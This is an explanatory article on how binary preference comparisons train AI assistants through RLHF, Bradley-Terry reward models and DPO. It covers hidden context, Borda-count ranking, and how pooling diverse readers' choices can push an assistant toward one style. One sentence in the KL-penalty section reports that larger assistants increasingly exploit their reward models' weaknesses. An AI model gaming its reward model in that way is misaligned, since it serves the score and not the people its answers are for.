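# Binary preference learning when several answers are acceptable: audience, context and the risk of one-style assistants

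## How choices between two answers train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its first training on large amounts of text, a model can continue a document but is unreliable as an assistant, so developers train it further in a second phase called post-training. They usually start with examples of good answers, then use feedback on answers the model has written itself. Since 2022, much of that feedback has come from people choosing between two answers to the same request. Each recorded choice, called a binary preference, shows which answer won but not why or by how much, and it does not allow ties. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many of these records to estimate what people prefer, then trains the assistant to produce more of it.

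For example, a partly trained assistant writes two answers to the prompt "Explain Schrödinger's cat". The first describes a cat in a sealed box with a device that releases poison if a single atom decays. It explains that quantum mechanics treats the unobserved atom as both decayed and not decayed, which seems to make the cat both dead and alive, and that Schrödinger meant the story to show how odd this is. The second answer gives the joint quantum state of the atom and cat, explains that the two are entangled, and discusses how contact with the surroundings suppresses interference between the "alive" and "dead" parts of the state. Both answers are correct. An annotator, a person the developer pays or asks to judge answers, reads both and chooses the first. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

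### Why developers collect comparisons

The developer could instead have asked the annotator to write the ideal explanation, but few annotators could do that well for quantum mechanics, and fewer still for everything people ask an assistant. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert says the method centres on the fact that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. If annotators marked answers out of ten, one might give a seven where another would give a five. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this inconsistency as the reason for showing people two outputs and asking which is better.

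Comparisons also reveal differences that ratings miss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate each of two answers on a five-point scale and then compare them. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Some interfaces let annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, or that the two are tied. Lambert describes the usual options in *Lecture 8* of his course. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has offered a tie button, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Wang and colleagues gave annotators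 three degrees of preference in each direction but no tie option, to make them choose.

Most of this detail disappears before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the graded judgments to a chosen answer and a rejected one. Wang and colleagues also dropped ties. They sent each pair to three to five people, averaged the three most similar judgments, and removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, typically because the annotators had disagreed.

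### From a click to a score

People's recorded choices cover only the answers they compared, so developers use those choices to train a reward model that can score other answers. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The classic design is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of the next word.

The link between scores and clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

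P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing because the prediction depends only on the gap, so a score is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

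Training starts with scores that are close to arbitrary and corrects them pair by pair. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores the plain explanation of the cat 1 point higher than the technical one. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the plain answer and 1.31 if the annotator picks the technical one. In the second case, the correction to the score gap is also almost three times as strong. When many people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability matches the share who chose each answer. If 73 annotators in 100 pick the plain explanation, the gap settles at about 1.

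Developers can put the degree of preference back into this loss. Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. This slightly raised the score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, from 91.5 to 92.7. A second method, which required a wider gap between the two answers' reward scores when the preference was stronger, brought no overall gain.

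### From a score to a changed assistant

The assistant now writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because one network produces every answer, training it toward plain language on the cat prompt and thousands of similar ones can also change how it explains entropy or inflation.

Left unchecked, this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes larger and more capable assistants increasingly exploiting the weaknesses of their reward models. The standard restraint is a KL penalty, which charges the assistant for moving away from the model it started from. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

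average score − β × KL(assistant, starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the assistant's probabilities for possible answers have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they are the same. Beta (β) sets how strongly training penalizes this change.

This trade-off has an exact solution. The best possible assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to

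starting probability × exp(score / β)

To see why, let π* be the assistant that this rule describes. The objective equals a constant minus β × KL(assistant, π*). The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the assistant matches π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

A smaller beta makes the optimal assistant favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly. Suppose the two cat explanations start out equally likely and the plain one scores 1 point higher. At a beta of 1, when the optimal assistant gives one of these two answers, it gives the plain one 73% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who prefer it. At a beta of 0.5, the figure rises to 88%. At 0.1, the plain answer is about 22,000 times as likely as the technical one, even though the reward model still predicts that more than a quarter of annotators would choose the technical one.

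Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues published it in May 2023, when, Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6*, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. The solution above derives the optimal assistant's probabilities from the scores, and DPO reverses this to derive the scores from the probabilities: an answer's score equals β × log(assistant's probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. The resulting loss depends only on the two answers' probabilities under the assistant and under the starting model, so developers can train the assistant directly on the stored clicks. Each click pushes up the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's,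 with each measured against its starting value. The mathematical equivalence assumes ideal training. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed stock of pairs, while reinforcement learning scores whatever the assistant currently writes, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, gives this as its reason for preferring the reward model.

### Tasks with one answer and tasks with many

Some requests don't need a vote between answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from the same course, compares two prompts. "What is the sum of all primes < 20?" has the answer 77, so a program can award one point for it and none for anything else. "Explain opportunity cost in economics" has no single correct answer, so a judge must weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness. The second prompt is an open-ended task, which is a request that more than one answer can satisfy. The lecture adds that this clean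 split is a teaching device. Some answers to open-ended tasks can also be checked and found false. For example, a checker could catch an explanation that says Schrödinger poisoned a real cat, but there would still be several true explanations to choose between.

Which of two answers is better may depend on something the prompt leaves out. "Explain Schrödinger's cat" could come from a twelve-year-old, a novelist who needs a metaphor, or a physics student the night before an exam. A plain story would waste the student's time, while the child would give up at the first equation. An annotator who chose the plain answer had some reader in mind, perhaps only themselves, but the stored record does not include that reader, which makes this a case of hidden context. The "chosen" label also means only that the answer beat the alternative on the screen. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often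 not correct in any global sense.

### Where comparisons remain in use

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, on human demonstrations, then built a reward model from human comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning. Much of this process has since changed, as Lambert and his former colleague Timbers show from published recipes in a 2026 Interconnects podcast, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. From 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable answers became the main part of post-training, and reward models were no longer the chief target of reinforcement learning.

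In mathematics and programming, automatic checks have largely replaced comparisons between answers. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes rewarding code by running it against tests and mathematics by verifying the final answer. A test can detect that a program crashes without anyone having to judge whether they prefer it to another program.

For open-ended tasks, the main alternative to preference comparisons is the rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) attaches a checklist to each prompt, has a language model judge the answer against it, and uses the result as the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most compelling for tasks that call for qualities such as good explanation or sound teaching. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends heavily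 on the judge. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks with rubrics and a model that judges answers by reasoning about them, and it needed only a small set of human annotations.

NVIDIA still uses comparisons to train models for conversation. For its 2026 model Nemotron 3.5 Super, it trained several specialists, then trained a single student model to imitate each one in its own field. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the chat specialist learned mainly by RLHF and that its training mix included newly collected preference data. The student imitated this specialist on 20% of its prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. To train the specialist, a judge compares each new answer with a fixed answer from another company's model. As with a rubric, the judge scores separate criteria, and the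 reward is the average of those scores.

Such systems often no longer use the single-number model described above as the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA recipe, uses a "generative" reward model, which reads two answers, reasons in writing about the strengths of each, and then scores and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such judges generalized better than Bradley-Terry models. These judges still learn from human choices, including visitors' votes on Arena. Rubrics can also be based on such choices. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the criteria and a second applies them, and both learn from pairs of answers with a 0 or 1 label marking the winner.

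DPO has fared worse, and Timbers says on Interconnects that almost no leading recipe still includes it, with Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, as the exception. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) still uses DPO for questions about images, but it treats the correct answer as the preferred one instead of relying on annotators' taste. Timbers suspects that the retreat from preference training is partly fashion, since NVIDIA reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super.

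It is harder to establish how much human choice goes into the best-known commercial assistants. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-made preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many teams use a ready-made reward model instead of any human data. *Rufus-Air* used such a model, with no new human labels, and found that it could not reliably judge whether answers met complex constraints. If a developer supplies principles for a comparison, the judge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* applies them; otherwise it judges by general helpfulness and quality.

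## What a single binary label leaves out

A binary label doesn't record the intended reader, how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer, whether they would choose the same way tomorrow, or whether they would have been content with either answer. Developers collect thousands of these labels, but the effects of the missing information don't necessarily average out, as a small invented example shows.

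### Beginners, experts and three answers

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask an assistant to explain Schrödinger's cat are beginners and 40% are experts, and that the annotators come from the same mix. The assistant can give the plain answer (P), the technical answer (T), or a layered answer (L) that opens with the plain story and follows it with the technical account. On a scale from 0 to 1, their usefulness is:

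| Answer | To a beginner | To an expert | Average over readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (P) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Layered (L) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Technical (T) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The layered answer is slightly inconvenient for everyone, since the beginner has to stop halfway and the expert has to skip the opening, but on average it is still the best of the three by a wide margin.

Each annotator always picks whichever answer is more useful to them. Beginners prefer P to L and L to T, while experts have the reverse order. So P beats L, P beats T, and L beats T, each 60% of the time. For a beginner, P scores a tenth of a point higher than L and a whole point higher than T, but each choice adds just one binary label to the data.

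A reward model has to give each answer a single score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley-Terry scores can match a set of choices exactly only if each answer can be assigned a number so that the odds between any two answers equal the ratio of their numbers. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. If P's number is 1.5 times L's, and L's is 1.5 times T's, then P should beat T at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. P actually beats T 60% of the time, so these choices don't meet the condition.

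Training therefore settles on a compromise. By symmetry L sits in the middle at 0, with P at some score s and T at −s. Writing σ(x) for the Bradley-Terry probability at a score gap of x, the loss is lowest where the wins that the formula predicts for P add up to the wins P actually had:

σ(s) + σ(2s) = 0.6 + 0.6

The solution is s ≈ 0.27, which gives scores of about +0.27 for P, 0 for L and −0.27 for T. These scores predict win rates of 57%, 57% and 63% instead of 60% for all three pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, when no scores match the data, training finds the scores whose predicted choices are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often.

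So the pooled ranking puts P first, although L is 50% more useful on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the term "mythical" user for the person such scores describe. Here, the mythical user ranks the answers as a beginner would but barely cares which one they get, unlike anyone in the example.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that usefulness can be compared across readers, so that 0.9 to an expert counts as much as 0.9 to a beginner. A critic could reject such comparisons altogether, or argue that experts have less at stake because they can look things up elsewhere. If the annotators' clicks stayed the same but an expert's usefulness counted a tenth as much as a beginner's, P would score 0.6 and L 0.576, and the pooled ranking would be right to put P first.

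The example also assumes that people always pick the answer they find better. Real annotators sometimes pick the slightly worse of two good answers, and how often they do so indicates how close the answers were. Suppose that large differences always decide the choice, but that readers pick the slightly better answer only some of the time. P stays ahead if they pick it more than 87.5% of the time. Below that rate, L overtakes P and the problem disappears. The problem therefore arises when people choose consistently even between answers that differ little to them.

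### From a small majority to nearly every answer

A gap of 0.27 is enough to make the optimal assistant strongly favor one answer, because it weights each answer by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the weights are about 15 for P, 1 for L and 0.07 for T. The assistant then gives the plain answer about 93% of the time, the layered one 6% of the time and the technical one hardly ever.

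Average usefulness is then about 0.62. An assistant that always gave the layered answer would reach 0.9. The untrained assistant, which chose among the three answers at random, averaged 0.63, so training has made the assistant very slightly worse for the average reader. Usefulness rose from 0.63 to 0.99 for beginners but fell from 0.63 to 0.06 for experts.

For a choice between two answers there is a simple rule, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive. If a share p of people prefer an answer, the optimal assistant gives it with a probability proportional to

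starting probability × p^(1/β)

They put the usual values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the share of people who prefer each answer to a power between 10 and 100. With equal starting probabilities and a beta of 0.1, an answer that 80% of people prefer makes up 99.9999% of the output, and one that 60% prefer makes up 98%. At a beta of 0.01, an answer that only 51% prefer also makes up 98%.

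These figures describe the optimal assistant under the training objective, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Slocum and colleagues point out that amplifying the majority preference can help when the dissenting labels are random errors, because it filters them out much as a majority vote would. But it can also remove harmless variation. In their example, people may have no strong preference between two synonyms, yet the optimal assistant can end up using one of them nearly all the time.

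The starting model's probabilities can also outweigh a preference, even with a much stronger KL penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". Suppose the starting assistant writes the plain answer 99 times for every technical one, and 60% of annotators prefer the technical one. A beta of 1 would reproduce the annotators' 60/40 split if the assistant started out giving both answers equally often. With the 99-to-1 start, the trained assistant still gives the plain answer more than 98% of the time. Lopsided starting probabilities are common because a language model's probabilities for two separately generated answers usually differ enormously, especially when one answer is much longer.

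### Hidden context and the Borda count

The example leaves out whether the annotator was a beginner or an expert. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not available to the model that learns from them. In the paper's formal model, usefulness depends on both the answer and a hidden variable z. The reward model is trained only on the share of people who chose each answer, averaged over all values of z.

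A single binary label doesn't record who the annotator was, the day or season when they judged, whether their attention lapsed, or what instructions they were following. One illustration is a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they needed to see how they could afford college.

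Siththaranjan and colleagues also produced the effect in a real dataset. Anthropic had asked some annotators which of two answers was more helpful and others which was more harmless, and developers often train on the two sets together. The researchers tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

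In the original data for that test, a model could usually guess from the prompt which instruction the annotator had followed, because people had written the harmlessness prompts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the instruction, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite one. Context is only partly hidden when the prompt contains clues to it. For example, a request that mentions tomorrow's physics exam reveals a good deal about who will read the answer.

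When context really is hidden, pooled training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. In the worked example, P wins 60% of its contests with each rival, for a count of 0.6. L wins 40% against P and 60% against T, for a count of 0.5. T wins 40% against each rival, for a count of 0.4. The fitted scores follow the same order.

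Siththaranjan and colleagues assume a fixed list of answers, unlimited comparisons, and pairs that come up equally often. The scores can take any values, with at most a small penalty on large ones. When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to any one score can reduce it. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this means that each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, which is the equation that gave 0.27 above. Now suppose answer A has a higher score than answer B. The formula gives A a better chance than B against any third answer, and a better than even chance against B itself, so A's predicted total is higher. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, A's actual total is higher too, and the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts. The penalty shifts the totals slightly without changing the order.

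Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO, which trains without a reward model, also raises and lowers the probabilities of answers in Borda order. Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions, since developers often collect only one pair of answers per prompt and rely on the network to generalize across prompts. The theorem describes the method's target, which a particular model may not reach.

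Borda counting and majority rule can pick different winners, although both put P first in the earlier example. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. Majority rule picks A, which is also the most useful answer on average in their example. But pooled training puts B first, because its frequent wins over C raise its Borda count (here, its average win rate) to 0.65, against A's 0.6. A review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), lists this among the known weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda counting.

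The same review warns that annotators who understand the rule can manipulate it by misreporting their preferences. In the worked example, the experts could easily do this by all pretending to prefer the layered answer (L) to the technical one (T). L would then beat T every time, and its count would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, ahead of P's 0.6. The experts would get an answer worth 0.9 to them instead of a useless one. The average reader would also gain in this case, but the rule doesn't guarantee that.

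The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three answers and two equally common types of user. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sample, DPO favours the second answer, which has the best average. Raising the third answer's share to 4% makes DPO favour the first answer, even though users' preferences are the same. More data does not fix this. To see how often sampling could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, treating the response options as the answers. Changing how often each option came up could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of the questions and could change the winner in 136 of them. This shows that the problem isn't limited to invented numbers, but survey options are not chatbot answers, so it remains unclear how common the problem is in training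 data. The worked example is unaffected because P beats both rivals by the same margin, so it ranks first however the answers are sampled.

### What comparisons cannot reveal about usefulness

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers correctly by average usefulness when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, changing each answer's usefulness independently and by amounts drawn from the same distribution. Moods and lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but expertise does not, because it changes the usefulness of the plain and technical answers in opposite directions and does not affect the layered one.

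Outside such cases, a better formula would not fix the method, because the labels lack the necessary information. Their proof needs only two answers, A and B, and two equally common kinds of reader. A is worth 0 to everyone. B could be worth 3 to half the readers and −1 to the rest, averaging 1, or it could be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, averaging −1. Half the readers choose B in both scenarios, so a method that uses only their choices must rank the answers the same way in both and will be wrong in one. This proof assumes that readers always choose the answer that is better for them. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to readers who choose with some randomness, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so long as the labels carry no information about who gave them.

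Binary labels can also produce the opposite error from the worked example, by favouring a compromise that few people want. In another case from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries have the higher average usefulness, yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count because it wins comparisons among the users who care least. In both examples, the result is misleading because the Borda count depends on which answer wins each comparison and hardly at all on how strongly users prefer it.

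It can be an advantage that a binary label doesn't record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences would have served the low-income students better, but that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be quite dangerous.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average usefulness a method delivers, in the worst possible population. In the worked example, the ratio is about 1.5. In their model, people choose somewhat randomly, and a parameter called beta (unrelated to the KL penalty) sets how sharply their choices respond to usefulness. When beta is 5, a person picks a perfectly useful answer over a useless one 99% of the time. At this value of beta, with many possible answers and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee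 a ratio below about 2.5. Pooled training without a KL penalty can have a higher ratio, but never above about 6.4.

Holding the assistant close to its starting model makes RLHF's worst case far more severe, with a ratio that can grow exponentially as people's choices become sharper. This happens because the reward model's fit is a compromise. It may be accurate about an answer that dominates the comparisons but inaccurate about two rarer ones, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model may let the assistant shift only between those two. These cases were constructed to be bad, so they limit what pooled training can guarantee but don't predict its usual results.

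### One even split, three explanations

The example so far has assumed that 60% of readers firmly want one thing and 40% another, but a developer looking at real labels sees only the 60-40 split. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly how much such a split leaves undetermined about readers' preferences.

They let a person's true response to a pair of answers be +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second, or 0 for neither, where 0 covers ties, refusals and an inability to compare. If the interface insists on a choice, a person whose response is 0 flips a fair coin. Each pair of answers then has three properties:

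- μ, the average lean: the share of people choosing the first answer minus the share choosing the second.
- τ, the persistent disagreement: how much people's own average leans vary from one person to the next, measured as a variance.
- α, the share of responses that are really 0.

Anonymous binary labels reveal μ and nothing more. For a given μ, every combination that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

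produces exactly the same stream of clicks. It isn't hard to see why. If each label comes from a new and unnamed person, it is a single +1 or −1, and the chance of a +1 is (1 + μ)/2 whatever lies behind it. A million more labels measure that chance more precisely and add nothing else.

A 50-50 split, where μ is 0, could come from a population in which everyone is alike and chooses at random on the day (τ = 0, α = 0), from two firm camps of equal size (τ = 1, α = 0), or from annotators who are all indifferent and flip a coin because the interface requires an answer (τ = 0, α = 1). The 60-40 split between P and L is just as ambiguous. In the worked example, it comes from beginners and experts with firm preferences, which puts τ at 0.96, its maximum for that split. The same labels would arise if every reader picked P six times out of ten, or if a fifth of readers wanted P and the rest didn't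 mind.

The right response depends on why the labels disagree. If the dissent is noise, the developer can follow the majority, and amplifying its preference is useful. If there are two firm camps, the assistant should fit its answer to the reader or find one that serves both. If nobody minds, either answer will do, and training the assistant toward one of them gains nothing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any procedure for telling two such cases apart from anonymous binary labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many labels it has. Labels on other prompts don't help, because their model doesn't restrict how a person's preferences on one prompt relate to those on another.

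### Asking the same person twice

One remedy is to show some annotators the same pair again. A person with a firm preference will repeat it, while one who chose at random will often switch.

This yields a simple test, which needs only two rates of disagreement. Code each choice as +1 or −1. Two choices U and V multiply to +1 if they agree and to −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is

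(1 − average of U × V) / 2

For two different people, the choices are independent and each averages μ, so their product averages μ². For one person asked twice, the product averages the square of that person's own lean. Taken over everybody, this is μ² + τ, because the average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance. Therefore

disagreement between people = (1 − μ²) / 2

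disagreement within a person = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

and subtracting leaves τ/2. Disagreement between people, minus disagreement within a person, is half the persistent disagreement.

Suppose two different annotators disagree about P and L 48% of the time, as a 60-40 split would produce, and annotators who see the pair again contradict themselves 18% of the time. The gap is 30 percentage points, and τ is 0.6. If the disagreement were pure noise, both rates would be 48% and τ would be 0. If every annotator always made the same choice, the rates would be 48% and 0%, and τ would be 0.96. A value of 0.6 would fit, for instance, beginners who choose P about 92% of the time and experts who choose it about 13% of the time. Most of the disagreement in that population is stable, and a developer who treated it as error would discard a real difference between readers.

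Shirali and colleagues get some of the same benefit by requiring only that labels come in pairs from the same person, even if the two labels concern different prompts. They train a model on these pairs to estimate how much people's preferences vary, then use the estimate to correct DPO's loss. In a small simulation with three types of user, the correction moved DPO away from a middling answer and toward the answers with the best average across users.

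Repeated questions cannot separate noise from indifference, since a person who doesn't care and a person who can't decide both flip back and forth. Separating them requires an option to abstain. α is then the share of people who abstain, and μ is still the difference between the shares choosing each answer. Abstentions alone leave τ unknown, because a 50-50 split among the people who chose could be noise or two camps. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats and abstentions together recover all three quantities. Common practice tends to discard this information, as Wang and colleagues did with ties.

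Saravanan and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated pairs of three kinds, for which the right response was to average out noise, to personalise, or to ask further. All three kinds had the same binary statistics, and a rule using binary labels alone did about as well as guessing. Adding repeats identified the pairs that called for personalising, and adding abstentions identified those that called for asking further, but only the two together reliably sorted all three. Because the simulated annotators obeyed the assumptions of the proofs, the experiments check the mathematics but don't show how real people would label.

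People could break those assumptions in predictable ways. The test assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, but an annotator who remembers the first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the disagreement look more persistent than it is. The test also assumes that an indifferent annotator who is forced to choose is equally likely to pick either answer. An indifferent annotator who always picks the longer answer, or the one on the left, will appear to have a preference.

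The test also needs many labels to classify one particular pair. By the formula in Saravanan and colleagues, guaranteeing a 95% chance of classifying a pair correctly takes about 15,000 repeated judgments and 61,000 ordinary ones when its τ and α lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. The guarantee is conservative, and the simulations needed far fewer, at most 64 repeats alongside 512 ordinary labels for each pair. Datasets with a handful of judgments per pair have fewer than even that. But the subtraction holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over a dataset. A developer could therefore repeat a modest sample of questions to learn how much of the disagreement persists overall.

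Even a clean measurement of τ is a limited guide to what readers need, because the test gives the same number when annotators disagree for different reasons. Two annotators may disagree every time because one is a beginner and the other an expert, or because one took "better" in the instructions to mean clearer and the other took it to mean more complete.

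## The case for one pooled preference

The failures of pooling described so far occur only when readers want different things. A defender of the method can reply that most people prefer the same qualities most of the time, and that anyone who wants something else can say so in the prompt. On this view, a developer should keep collecting simple comparisons, fit one reward model to all of them, and spend the savings on more data.

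### Preferences that most people share

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for the reasons behind visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). From 33,000 conversations, they kept the 18,319 that were in English, had only one prompt and did not end in a tie. For each one, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt, both answers and the visitor's choice, and asked which preferences could explain the choice. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different phrases, then merged similar ones into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity appeared among the reasons for 48% of choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. Most choices had two reasons.

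These 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 phrases. The paper describes this as capturing 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but the figure doesn't measure how well the categories predict anyone's choice. As a check, the researchers showed 50 people 20 pairs each, told them which answer had won, and offered six possible reasons. People selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" 8% of the time. They were explaining a stranger's vote, so their agreement makes the reasons plausible but doesn't establish why the original voter chose that answer.

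The study has no information about what the voters knew, so it cannot compare beginners with experts. People can also disagree completely about answers when the same 21 categories cover their reasons. For example, a beginner might pick the plain account of Schrödinger's cat for its clarity, while an expert picks the technical one for its thoroughness. Vodrahalli and colleagues themselves suggest describing each user by their mix of the categories and tuning models to match.

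A stricter test is whether a short list of features predicts which answer wins. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, tried this on seven preference datasets after filtering out prompts with objectively correct answers. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, such as emojis or refusals, then predicted the winner from those differences. With an average of four features active per pair, the predictions achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Across the datasets, people favoured direct, on-topic answers and preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs, although the researchers estimated that 18% of annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to lists. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset.

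Preferences learned in one field can also carry over to others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A model trained only on the mathematics forum and one trained on the whole network both predicted Arena visitors' choices with about 63% accuracy. When the researchers scaled up to 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters, the models became steadily better at detecting flawed answers, and the larger ones also became better at recognising correct answers. The models did not clearly improve on tests of subjective preference. The researchers suspect this is because the models became more neutral about style, while those tests reward particular styles.

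### What averaging buys

Suppose one answer is clearer and each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing it. A single label is then wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote of five annotators is wrong 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is wrong less than 2% of the time. This assumes that annotators make errors independently. If they share a bias toward longer answers, averaging their labels will not remove it.

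Developers may not need many votes on each pair, because a model can average across similar prompts. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what share of a population would prefer each answer. With a budget of 50,000 labels, they compared ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs with one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. Training on single votes gave more accurate predictions. For one of the models, the mean squared error was 0.076, against 0.097 with ten votes per pair. The two training methods also differed, so the wider range of prompts may not explain the whole improvement. The votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people.

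Pooling also works well when there is little data on each person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which people from around the world rated answers from 21 models. A simple model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding information about the individual raised this by 0.13 percentage points at best, while using a stronger pooled model raised it by 1.11 points. People differed in stable ways, above all in how much they rewarded length. But with a median of six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could not estimate individual tastes precisely enough to help much.

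### Naming the reader in the prompt

Because a reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, the same model can score the plain explanation higher for "Explain Schrödinger's cat to a ten-year-old" and the technical one higher for "Explain Schrödinger's cat to a physics student". In the worked example, if every reader says which kind they are and annotators judge accordingly, the annotators no longer disagree. The trained assistant then gives each reader an answer worth close to 1, more than even the layered answer's 0.9.

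*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so pooled training can learn which style suits which kind of request. The researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for a blind comparison of several assistants. Participants rated a model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled choices 4.3 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the generic model it started from. A version that also learned from each person's own past choices gained 5.8 points, so pooled training achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. However, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply when the researchers adjusted for its longer answers.

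Naming the reader doesn't help people who just type "Explain Schrödinger's cat". In the worked example, the pooled assistant's average usefulness to such readers was 0.62. If beginners and experts are equally likely to identify themselves, about 74% of them would have to do so for this assistant to match one that always gave the layered answer. Beginners also may not know that explanations come at different levels, or which level to ask for.

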